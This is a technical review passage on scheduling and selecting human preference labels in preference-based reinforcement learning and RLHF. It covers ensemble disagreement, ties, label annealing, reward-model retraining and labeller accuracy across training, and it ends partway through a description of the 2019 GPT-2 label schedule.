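Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is probably most useful when there are few labels, because the models may have learned different false rules from their different samples of those labels. Before training, their disagreement reflects only their random initial weights. When the policy moves into new behaviour, the models may agree and all be wrong, because they share a network design, a training method and most of their labels.

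For example, suppose that every labelled clip shows a robot leaning forward by 0 to 10 degrees, and that leaning further within this range makes it walk faster. Three reward models trained on these labels give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per degree. At 30 degrees the robot would fall over, but the models score 30 degrees above 10 by 18, 20 and 22 points, so all three predict with almost 100% probability that 30 is better. For two clips within the labelled range that differ by one degree, they predict with 71%, 73% and 75% probability that the larger lean is better. The variance between the models' predictions is therefore higher for this pair, which they rank correctly, than for the comparison with 30 degrees, which they get wrong.

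A project that chooses all its queries by disagreement between reward models could therefore miss a loophole that every model scores too highly. Labelling some random clips of the current policy reduces this risk.

### Three conflicting results

Experiments disagree about whether to choose queries by disagreement:

- Christiano and colleagues (2017) compared it with random choice on robot tasks and Atari games, and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.
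- Ibarz and colleagues (2018) found that the same kind of estimate did not improve on random choice in Atari and slowed down updates to the reward model. They went back to one reward model and random clips.
- Lee and colleagues (2021) found in B-Pref that disagreement and entropy both beat random choice when PEBBLE trained a four-legged robot, Quadruped, with a budget of 2,000 queries and ten runs.

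Ibarz and colleagues report their result in one sentence and give no figures. Lee and colleagues give the most detailed comparison, but it covers one robot. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* later adopted disagreement because of the B-Pref result, so that choice is not independent support.

The learning algorithm might explain part of the conflict. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, while PEBBLE reuses old experience. But Ibarz and colleagues also reused old experience and saw no benefit, so this difference can't fully explain it. The algorithm may still matter in other ways. When Ibarz and colleagues trained policies from preferences without demonstrations, they scored about 100 in Breakout and 3,000 in Beam Rider with 6,800 labels. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 algorithm had scored about 20 and 10,000 with 5,500 labels.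 Differences this large could easily hide the effect of query choice, and none of the three projects tested the same query rules across several learning algorithms on the same tasks.

Differences between tasks are a better-supported explanation, since the effect varied between tasks even within the 2017 project. Disagreement has also worked well with fixed data, where no policy changes during labelling. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found it the best of several query rules on two maze tasks. On one maze, a policy trained with 15 queries performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), apparently an earlier version of the same study, measured accuracy on held-out pairs in a traffic-merging task. After ten rounds of queries, accuracy averaged over three runs was 88.1% with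 disagreement and 84.1% with random choice. Another rule, which estimated information gain by randomly switching off parts of one network, reached 89.3%.

In these studies, the behaviour available for labelling stayed the same. During ordinary training, an uncertain pair may show behaviour that the policy no longer produces, a problem called query-policy misalignment. Choosing uncertain pairs could therefore waste labels when the policy is changing, even if it is useful with fixed data.

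#### Pairs that people can't tell apart

Choosing pairs by disagreement could also fail if the two clips in a pair look the same. Lee and colleagues tested this with a synthetic labeller that declared a tie when two clips' rewards differed by less than a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. The rules based on uncertainty produced more ties than the others but still led to better policies.

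A tie can be informative. Its average push towards A is 0.5 − p, where p is the model's probability that A is better. If p was 0.95, a tie moves the scores back towards each other with strength 0.45. On Quadruped, labellers that declared ties or skipped poor pairs were more useful than one that always picked the clip with the higher reward.

Ties therefore don't explain why disagreement failed elsewhere, at least when the labeller reports them correctly, but people may guess instead. *SENIOR* warns that uncertain clips can show a robot barely moving, and people may then label them wrongly. It selects pairs with obvious movement in different directions, and adds a bonus for exploring situations that people seem to prefer but the policy has rarely visited. Together, these changes raised PEBBLE's average success on six robot-arm tasks from 53% to 86%.

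But the labeller in that comparison was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward, so the improvement can't have come from fewer human mistakes. The exploration bonus may account for much of it. Christiano and colleagues also used synthetic labels in their comparison, so human confusion can't explain the harm they found either. Confusion could still be a problem for projects with human labellers.

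#### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Ellis and colleagues argue that a reward model can be uncertain about reward parameters that make no difference to the policy. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, similarly argue that a wide range of uncertainty about a pair of responses is a poor reason to request a label when the preferred response is already clear.

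Suppose the estimated score difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair of responses and between −0.3 and 0.7 for another. The first range is four times as wide, but every value in it favours the same response. The second includes zero, so it leaves the preferred response in doubt. Zhao and Jun report that their methods, which concentrate on pairs like the second, need fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

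Their aim is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, which a policy may not need. If two responses are almost equally good, choosing the worse one makes little difference, so a label on a pair with a larger possible loss could be worth more.

### Using uncertainty to decide when to ask

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists several uses of disagreement between reward models. Developers can lower the reward where the models disagree, use the disagreement to select pairs to label, or reward a policy for reaching situations where the models disagree. *SENIOR* tested the last use with RUNE, a method built on PEBBLE. RUNE averaged 60% success on the six arm tasks, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. These uses affect how the policy trains or which pairs people see, but not when the next query happens.

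Zhao and Jun's criterion suggests that, for a fixed pool of pairs, the project can stop collecting labels once the preferred response is clear in every pair. A changing policy keeps adding new pairs, so the project would have to resume collecting labels when the preferred response is unclear in some of them. A timing rule based only on an ensemble's uncertainty could also stop too early, because the ensemble's members can agree on a wrong answer.

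Fresh labels give a safer signal of when to collect more. For example, a project could label 50 random pairs from the current policy at regular intervals. If the reward model's confidence implies 80% accuracy on these pairs but it gets only 60% right, the difference is more than three standard errors, which is a good reason to collect more labels. If it gets 78% right, the project can save its labels for later. This rule still needs testing against fixed schedules, and it would miss errors on behaviour that the policy avoids.

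### Corrections move the target

Every change to the reward model changes what the policy is supposed to maximise. Suppose a robot leans on a table at every step and earns 2 points each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value function learns to predict a discounted total of 200 points. If new labels reduce the reward for leaning to zero, that prediction becomes 200 points too high. Until the value function has learned from the new rewards, it can steer the policy towards leaning, even though leaning now earns nothing.

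A correction can also change the rewards for behaviour that nobody relabelled. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards every 100,000 steps to keep the standard deviation at 0.05 on the labelled clips, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of rewards. If four equally common behaviours score 0, 1, 2 and 9, the rescaled gap between the first two is about 0.014. If new labels that involve neither of those two reduce the 9 to 0, the gap grows to about 0.060. The extra reward for choosing the second behaviour over the first is then more than four times as large.

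Lee and colleagues say that soft actor-critic, the algorithm inside PEBBLE, is more sensitive to a changing reward than the on-policy algorithm PPO because it reuses past experience. But PEBBLE, which rescores its old experience after each reward model update, still did better than a PPO version of the 2017 method in most of their experiments. A project can therefore use an algorithm that is sensitive to reward changes if it keeps its stored scores up to date.

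Late corrections may also take longer to work because of training settings unrelated to the labels. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the policy's learning rate fell steadily through the run. By 40 million steps it was half its original value, so the policy would respond more slowly to a correction than at the start.

Some policies that overoptimise an early reward model don't recover even when the reward model improves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained language models in four rounds, collecting synthetic labels on the latest policy each time. Policies that carried over training from earlier rounds often failed to recover. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could move. Correcting the reward model late can therefore mean discarding earlier policy training.

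Changes to the reward model during policy training aren't always a serious problem, since the Atari policies trained on frozen reward models did not do significantly better. But those policies also got no new labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those changes.

### Retraining or continuing

When new labels arrive, developers can continue training the existing reward model or train a new one from the start. Continuing takes less compute and usually changes the scores gradually, which makes it easier for the policy to adapt. But it also means the reward model trains on the earliest labels many more times than on the latest ones.

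Ibarz and colleagues kept training one reward model on all its labels. After each block of 100,000 steps, the software drew 100,000 labelled pairs at random from the store, which was about 200 draws per label when there were 500 labels and about 15 when there were 6,800. Over all 500 blocks, a label from the start was drawn at least 7,000 times on average, while a label from the last block was drawn about 15 times. The model may therefore overfit its early labels while barely learning from the latest ones.

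Retraining the reward model can give every label the same number of passes and remove patterns the model learned from a small early set. But two models trained on the same labels can give different scores to behaviour the labels don't cover, so replacing one with the other can change the policy's target even where people have given no new information.

In Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments, resetting the reward model worked better than continuing to train it. But they reset it to pre-trained weights, so the result may not apply to a model that restarts from random weights.

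Wolf and colleagues started every new reward model from the same base model and trained it for five passes through the chosen labels. They compared keeping only the latest round's labels, pooling the labels from all rounds, and sampling from each round to keep the total constant. Pooling gave much higher true reward than the other two methods. This is evidence for keeping old labels when retraining, but because every version started from the same base, the experiment didn't test whether retraining is better than continuing to train the existing reward model.

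Pooling labels from all rounds takes more computing time. Over four equal rounds, the reward models train on a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds' worth of labels, compared with 4 if each uses only the latest. The extra labels are especially valuable in a small project. Wolf and colleagues collected labels for 1,000 prompts per round, so discarding earlier labels would leave a new reward model with only about 1,000 comparisons and a greater risk of overfitting.

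## Do people judge early behaviour better than late behaviour?

New labels help a reward model only if they are good, and people may not judge equally well throughout training. Clips can be hard to compare early on because the behaviour is too clumsy, and later because the clips are too alike. In the most detailed study of this question, people agreed with each other more as training went on, but the policies trained on their labels ended up performing worse than those trained on synthetic labels.

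### Two labellers on the same robot

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. The policy explored for 10,000 steps without labels. Ten rounds of labelling followed, 20,000 steps apart, ending at step 190,000. The policy then trained until step 500,000 without new labels.

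In each round, 50 crowd workers judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could pick either clip, call it a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs where the majority answered "cannot tell", at most 27 in a round, and trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs. In all, about 2,000 people from 46 countries gave roughly 280,000 answers.

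The synthetic labeller always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows normalised returns, which are a policy's true reward divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. Each cell gives the human result, then the synthetic result, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Test after round one | Steps 0 to 190,000 | Steps 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
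| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first column comes from a separate test, in which the crowd and the synthetic labeller judged the same first-round pairs and the policies then trained for 20,000 steps. Human labels produced the better policy on all three tasks, even though the synthetic labels came from the same true reward used to score the policies. The two sets of labels agreed on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

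Metcalf and colleagues think the early advantage arose because the crowd declared many ties, while the synthetic labeller always picked a winner, however small the difference. They didn't test this by letting the synthetic labeller declare ties on the same pairs. The advantage was also brief, since the two groups scored almost the same over the first 190,000 steps as a whole. The 1.01 for running is measured against a policy that had trained just as briefly, so it doesn't mean that the robot could run.

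### Why the human-trained policies fell behind

After the last round, the policies trained on synthetic labels pulled ahead of those trained on human labels on every task. The researchers say this is because good behaviours are hard to tell apart, so people could no longer guide the policy once its clips resembled the target. The walking results fit this explanation, as human and synthetic labels matched less often in the last two rounds. But for standing and running, the labels matched slightly more often towards the end, and standing had by far the largest performance gap.

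Mistakes from any round of labelling could also explain the gap. It opened when labelling stopped and both groups went on to train for 310,000 steps on a fixed reward model, with no new labels to correct earlier mistakes. The two groups had also trained on different clips after the first round, because each policy produced its own. To isolate late judgement, the researchers would have had to repeat their first-round test with late clips, with both labellers judging the same pairs and both groups training from the same policy. The evidence comes from a single simulated body.

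People may also have wanted something different from what the reward function measures. In Metcalf and colleagues' examples, the policy that learned to walk from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground. In a small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's true reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A human label that contradicts the synthetic one is therefore not always a mistake.

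### Agreement over training

Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across the three tasks, agreement between people (κ) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers take this as a sign that choosing became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation for the gap in performance, although people can agree with each other and still disagree with the reward function.

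A simplified case shows what these values could mean for a single labeller. Suppose there are only two answers, and each person independently picks the better clip with probability p. Two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and chance agreement is one half, so

κ = (2p − 1)²

A κ of 0.1 then corresponds to people being right 66% of the time, and a κ of 0.45 to 84%. By this estimate, a majority vote would need nine people in the first round to match the accuracy of one person in the last. These figures are rough because the real workers had four possible answers and some pairs were harder than others.

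With 50 people each judging a pair at 66% accuracy, the majority would be right about 99% of the time, so the study removed most of the random error from its early labels. A project that pays one person per pair would keep that error, and its early labels could well be its noisiest. The good first-round results show only that early labels can be useful when many people judge each pair.

### Close pairs

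Other studies suggest that accuracy depends mainly on how close the two clips are in quality. In the *S-EPOA* (2024) experiments with humans, people's labels matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward shrank.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot, along with a video of the posture they should look for. When the two clips were about equally far from that posture, people answered "can't decide" roughly 60% of the time. When the difference was large, everyone could decide. When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

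Late clips are harder to judge if the policy has settled into one way of behaving, but they may be easier to judge than early clips if the policy is still changing. The walker's later clips seem to have been easier to judge, at least until labelling stopped.

The evidence on language models also concerns pairs of similar quality, and none of it follows one model through training. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to rank research reports from six AI systems. The experts agreed on 55% of pairs from the two best systems and 73% of pairs from the best and worst. If one expert called a tie and another had a preference, this was counted as a disagreement, which lowers both figures. The comparison shows that similar quality makes judging harder, but it doesn't show whether two excellent reports are harder to compare than two equally similar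 poor ones.

People also contradict themselves on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language-model responses after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

Experts can often still agree when they compare better responses. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement can also depend on the subject, and was higher on law and regulation (κ of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

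### What this means for waiting

Later labels are more relevant to the final policy but may be noisier. To compare the two effects, we can count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so that a label with probability p of being correct has an average value of 2p − 1. If people are right 84% of the time in the middle of training but only 60% of the time once the clips look alike, the average value falls from 0.68 to 0.20. A late label then has to be more than three times as relevant to be equally useful.

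This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal clips does little harm if the mistakes go both ways, because the reward model learns that the clips are about equally good. Consistent mistakes do more harm. For example, if people always prefer the faster of two good walks, the policy may learn to run instead of walk.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest while the policy's behaviour is still becoming easier to judge. A project can check whether it has passed that point by giving some pairs in each round to two people and measuring how often they agree. If agreement starts to fall, waiting longer may make the feedback more relevant but less accurate, and the project may do better to change how it asks for preferences.

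### Letting people decline to choose

The simplest remedy is to accept ties. When two clips are equally good, a single tie trains the reward model towards equal scores. Forced guesses do the same on average, but each is off by 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the average of 16 guesses is still typically off by about 0.125.

Lee and colleagues likewise found ties and skipped queries useful on their four-legged robot, whereas wrong answers often led to poor policies. These results suggest that letting people answer "equal" or "can't tell" is better than forcing them to guess.

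However, declining to choose makes preferences slower to collect. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants took about 7 seconds per answer, so if 60% of answers express no preference, each preference takes about 17.5 seconds. People can also overuse ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators marked between 0% and 25.7% of pairs as ties, and those who used more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that too many ties may hide real differences in quality.

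### Showing clearer pairs

Software can also look for pairs that should be easy to compare. *SENIOR* does this for robot arms in two steps:

1. It estimates how tightly the gripper's positions cluster in each clip, and keeps the pairs with the least clustering. This removes clips where the arm barely moves.
2. It finds the main direction of movement in each remaining clip, and selects the pairs whose directions differ most.

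*SENIOR*'s selection rule and exploration bonus together raised the average success of MRN, another preference-based algorithm, from 54% to 97% on six robot-arm tasks. Each also improved on MRN when used without the other. The selection rule contributed most on locking a door, and the exploration bonus on pressing a handle. With the selection rule, success fell sharply when the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong. A program supplied all the labels, and the researchers never measured whether people find the selected pairs easier to judge.

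The rule may also suit early training better than late. A skilled arm moves towards its target in much the same way every time, so few pairs of clips show different directions. If the last skill the arm has to learn is holding a door still, the rule's first step would remove the clips people need to see.

DAPPER addresses the similarity of late clips by training a new policy from scratch after every ten queries and comparing it with earlier ones. A policy that only receives small updates keeps producing similar behaviour. A second network learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict which policies people can tell apart, and the new policy earns extra reward for being easy to distinguish from the old ones.

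Kadokawa and colleagues tested this with a synthetic labeller that could not decide on close pairs. At the strictest setting, DAPPER reached the target posture, while the methods that compared clips from a single policy failed within 2,000 queries. Without the extra reward for being distinguishable, DAPPER needed more than three times as many queries. DAPPER also did better than the basic single-policy method when the labeller could judge every pair, so part of its advantage comes from more varied behaviour. However, it requires a great deal of retraining, and one clip in each pair comes from an older policy.

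Clear pairs aren't always the most useful. Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random. The normalised returns were:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
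| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Using only contested pairs was a poor choice, but removing them didn't reliably help. One possible reason is that a reward model trained only on obvious differences never learns which differences are unimportant. The test used only first-round clips, so late clips could give a different result.

### Telling people what to look for

Merker and colleagues added a short explanation before the queries that named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked people to focus on it. In their user study, these explanations improved the learned reward more when the robot also had an informed prior. People also found the queries easier to answer and reported a lower workload. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference for having explanations.

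Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature. One was unsure how much weight to give it against the others, and another preferred to balance the features. The simulations showed a related problem when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. Explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more answers came in. If people consider only a robot's distance from a person, their answers can't show how much of that distance they would give up to keep its coffee cup upright.

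This could be a serious limitation late in training, when a competent policy's remaining faults may be mostly in how it balances features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot resolves each feature, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions partway through would make the queries harder to answer.

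## Which collection schedule does best on a fixed label budget?

Researchers have not found a schedule that clearly beats the others. In the 2017 experiments, collecting every label from an untrained policy gave poor results. The most direct comparison of schedules that keep collecting during training found little difference between them. The exact schedule may therefore matter less than collecting enough labels both before and after the policy improves.

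### Label annealing in numbers

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected 25% of their labels from an untrained policy. They then lowered the labelling rate in proportion to

c / (T + c)

where T is the number of steps so far and c is 2 million. The rate halves after c steps, and after 10c steps it is one-eleventh of its starting value. For Atari, both they and Ibarz and colleagues set c to 5 million.

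Adding up the rate over training shows how quickly the budget goes. The integral of c / (T + c) from the start to step T is c × log(1 + T/c). Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 of their 6,800 labels before reinforcement learning began and then trained for 50 million steps, so the number of labels collected by step T was about

500 + 6,300 × log(1 + T / 5,000,000) / log 11

Dividing by log 11 makes the final total 6,800. The table compares this schedule with one that also starts with 500 labels but spreads the rest evenly.

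| Training completed | Labels used with annealing | Share of budget | Share with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,320 | 34% | 17% |
| 25% | 3,790 | 56% | 31% |
| 50% | 5,210 | 77% | 54% |
| 75% | 6,120 | 90% | 77% |

This schedule uses half the label budget in about the first 10 million steps, a fifth of the run. The collection rate falls from about 52 new labels per 100,000 steps at the start to 5 at the end. But about 680 labels remain for the last quarter of training, so this schedule is very different from collecting everything early.

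Changing c can make annealing almost even or very steep. In a run of 50 million steps, the first tenth of training gets 29% of the labels collected after the opening batch when c is 5 million. It would get 14% with c at 50 million and 52% with c at 500,000. Neither team tested different values of c or compared annealing with an even spread of labels.

Annealing is still in use. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes collecting feedback more often at the start, partly to limit the effect of the reward model's random initial settings, and less often later to allow for agent lag.

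### Uniform, decreasing and increasing schedules

B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, compared three schedules with the same total number of labels. The uniform schedule had the same number of queries in every session. The decreasing schedule started with a session twice that size and then tapered off, while the increasing schedule started with a session half that size and then grew. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE ten times with each schedule, using a synthetic labeller that never erred. In most environments, neither alternative improved much on the uniform schedule, and the paper describes both as less effective.

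This is only weak evidence against annealing, because the schedules were fairly similar. B-Pref's standard settings for walking robots divide the budget into ten sessions. With 1,000 labels, the first session would have 100 queries under the uniform schedule, 200 under the decreasing one and 50 under the increasing one. Doubling the first session moves only 10% of the budget. Ibarz and colleagues used a much steeper schedule, in which the labelling rate after the opening batch starts at about four times its average.

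Small changes in timing are also hard to detect when results vary so much between runs. Ibarz and colleagues halved the budget from 6,800 labels to 3,400 for policies trained without demonstrations. The score fell from 100 to 40 in Breakout, from 1,600 to 1,400 in Enduro and from 1,000 to 800 in Seaquest. It stayed at 19 in Pong, and rose from 3,000 to 4,000 in Beam Rider and from 5,800 to 7,800 in Q\*bert. Since removing half the labels had such mixed effects, we shouldn't expect a clear effect from changing when a tenth of them are collected.

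PEBBLE explores before the first query and rescores old experience, which also reduces the problems that a good schedule would solve. Its late queries can still show old behaviour, so early and late labels differ less. The schedule could matter more for an algorithm without these features.

All three schedules collected labels throughout training, so the comparison did not cover a very large opening batch or a long wait before the first label. A more decisive experiment would vary the share of labels collected before training, for example from 5% to 75%, and repeat this with several learning algorithms and realistic delays.

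Some evidence suggests that an annotation budget can often be split in many ways with nearly equal results. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) divided a fixed budget between the written examples a language model first learns from and the annotation for reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best one. But these splits are between kinds of annotation, and the paper leaves schedules that alternate between the two kinds to future work.

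### An invented example with two regions

The example below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It shows how a moderate opening batch can beat both extremes.

A project has 100 labels, and the policy's behaviour falls into two regions, A and B. After n labels in a region, the reward model's error there is 1/√n. The other rules are:

- The initial policy mostly stays in A, so 95% of the labels on its behaviour fall in A and 5% in B.
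- An improved policy mostly stays in B, so 80% of the labels on its behaviour fall in B and 20% in A.
- The policy improves only if the first batch gives A at least 20 labels. With fewer, it settles into bad habits and never improves.

The project cares mostly about B, where a good policy spends its time:

final error = 0.2 / √(labels in A) + 0.8 / √(labels in B)

If the first batch has 25 labels, about 24 of them fall in A. That is enough to improve the policy, so the other 75 labels are collected on the improved policy. The totals are 38.75 labels in A and 61.25 in B, and the final error is 0.134.

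| First batch | Labels in A | Labels in B | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.378 |
| 50 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0.149 |
| 25 | 38.75 | 61.25 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 95 | 5 | 0.378 |

With a first batch of 10, the project reserves 90 labels for a better policy, but the policy never improves. The 90 labels then cover the same regions as the first 10, and the result is as bad as collecting all 100 at the start.

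Asking for too few labels early is much worse here than asking for too many. The best first batch has 22 labels and gives an error of 0.133. A first batch of 21 raises the error to 0.378, while a batch of 50 raises it only to 0.149. In a real project, the team wouldn't know the smallest batch that is enough. Asking for 50 labels would give a lower error on average than asking for 25 if 50 were sure to be enough and there were more than about a 6% chance that 25 were too few.

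If the policy needs a fixed number of labels to get started, a small project should collect a larger share of its labels early than a large one. In the example, 22 labels would be 44% of a budget of 50 but only 2.2% of a budget of 1,000. Christiano and colleagues' choices fit this pattern. They collected 175 of 700 labels at the start for robots and 500 of 5,500 for Atari, although the tasks differed too. Ibarz and colleagues instead shrank the opening batch along with the budget, down to 83 labels out of 1,133. That may have been safer for them because demonstrations had already taught the policy to play a little.

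Agent lag has the same effect as making the first batch too large. Suppose the project collects 25 labels and keeps asking, so that 30 of the remaining 75 arrive before the policy has adapted and still describe the initial policy. The totals become 61.25 labels in A and 38.75 in B, and the error rises from 0.134 to 0.154. A first batch of 50 followed by a pause would have done slightly better.

A small change to the rules also produces a result like B-Pref's. Suppose the policy improves as soon as A has 20 labels in total, from any number of sessions, and always adapts before the next session. Three schedules with ten sessions each then give almost the same error:

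| Schedule | Labels per session | Labels used before the policy improves | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 each time | 30 | 0.136 |
| Decreasing | 20, 16, 13, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 | 36 | 0.139 |
| Increasing | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 26 | 0.135 |

A slow start now delays improvement instead of reducing accuracy. The policy improves after the fourth session with the increasing schedule, compared with the second for the decreasing schedule. The delay would matter if training had to end soon afterwards, or if people were already using the system.

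### A few large batches

A project may prefer fewer rounds of questions because each round can mean waiting for answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, using fewer rounds does little harm. Their algorithm collects pairs of recordings and tracks how much information comparing them would provide. It asks people for a batch of labels only when this measure has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last batch.

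If there is only one feature, the measure is a starting constant plus the sum of the squared differences between the paired recordings. Suppose the constant is 1, every pair differs by 1, and C is 1, so the measure has to double with each batch. The batches then contain about 1, 2, 4, 8 labels and so on. Ten batches cover roughly the first 1,000 labels, and twenty cover the first million. Early batches are small because a few labels can change the estimated reward a lot, whereas a few more after the first 500 would change it very little.

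With d features and T rounds of training, the number of batches is at most

[d / log(1 + C)] × log(1 + sT/d)

where s depends on the size of the features and a setting of the algorithm. If d is 10 and both s and C are 1, this gives at most 66 batches for 1,000 rounds and 166 for a million. Raising C from 1 to 3 halves the limit on the number of batches but raises the bound on regret by about 41%, because that bound grows with √(1 + C).

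The batches grow during training, but they also become less frequent. Because this algorithm produces one candidate pair in every round, its labelling rate can stay level. The larger batches therefore don't contradict label annealing, which reduces the number of labels per training step.

Batching reduces the number of waits but doesn't by itself reduce the number of labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, keeping regret growth to √T takes a number of labels proportional to T. To save labels in easier cases, their software selects the most informative pairs in each batch and stops once those pairs would provide as much information as the whole batch. They tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with synthetic labels and ten runs per version. The version with selection performed best and needed far fewer labels than the others.

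The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it tries. It bounds total regret over the run. The separate guarantee for the final policy applies to a version that requests a label in every round, so it doesn't cover a project that collects labels in batches and where only the final policy matters.

Collecting labels in a few rounds also worked well in an experiment with language-model data. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that spreading human annotation over four rounds improved results by up to 4.2% over doing it all at once. In a preliminary test, smaller batches brought no significant further benefit. The paper recommends about two batches, because each extra round adds computing time and another wait for annotators. The gain probably came from using earlier answers to choose later questions. An improving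 policy can't explain it, because the comparisons came from existing datasets.

### Schedules that adapt during training

A fixed schedule can't be adjusted if the policy learns faster than expected or starts behaving in unfamiliar ways. Lee and colleagues suggested adapting the schedule with meta-gradients, which adjust a training setting according to its estimated effect on performance. This would be hard with human labels, because researchers can't measure the true reward or undo labelling they have already done.

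Theoretical work has concentrated on simpler threshold rules. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, analyse an algorithm that considers one pair of recordings per round. It repeatedly draws two plausible rewards at random from its current estimate, measures how much they disagree about the difference in reward between the recordings, and requests a label only if the average disagreement is above a threshold ε.

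In a simplified case with one feature, every pair differs by 1 and the standard deviation of the estimated weight is 1/√n after n labels. The average disagreement is then about 1.13/√n. With ε at 0.1, the algorithm collects a label for every pair until it has about 130, then stops. Halving ε would roughly quadruple that number.

The questions start again if the policy later produces pairs that differ by 2, which doubles the disagreement, or if the recordings begin to differ in a feature that earlier labels didn't cover. The rule therefore acts like steep label annealing while the policy's behaviour is stable, but labelling can speed up again when the behaviour changes.

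Wu and Sun prove that the algorithm achieves a nearly optimal trade-off between regret and the number of labels if the environment and the reward have a known linear structure. They also have people compare a recording from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, because two recordings of the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes less random.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses a similar rule for choosing between possible responses. Its algorithm skips comparisons whose answers are nearly certain and leaves the policy unchanged when it does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of labels grows at most in proportion to d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response and any worse one. This limit doesn't depend on the length of training, so questions must eventually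 become rare.

An algorithm could also request a comparison when its best options look about equally good. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes this for bandits in which each comparison has a cost, and includes preliminary tests with ten actions and 300 rounds. But a rule based only on closeness could waste labels, because two equally good actions remain close however often people compare them.

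Threshold rules are awkward to use with a fixed budget, because the threshold determines how many labels the algorithm requests. If it is too low, the labels run out before the policy reaches the behaviour that matters, and if it is too high, some are never used. Efroni and colleagues solve this for bandits by tying the threshold to the size of the budget, but there is no formula for how fast a neural reward model's uncertainty will fall. A practical compromise would be to reserve some labels for each stage of training and use a threshold only to decide when to request them.

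## What has been found for language models, where labels come in rounds?

Vendors deliver labels in batches, so developers of language models can seldom request one comparison at a time, as a threshold rule requires. Early labels usually compare responses from a previous version of the model or from other developers' models. Even these responses are worth judging, because the starting policy already writes fluent text. Developers therefore often choose between reusing these comparisons and paying for new ones on the latest version's responses.

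### From continuous labelling to batches

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried both offline and online collection with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In offline collection, people judged only the original model's responses, before training began. In online collection, they also judged the current policy's responses throughout training. For each query, people picked the best of four responses.

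In the online runs, the number of labels due before episode n (an episode is one prompt and one response) was

labels due = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/E)²]

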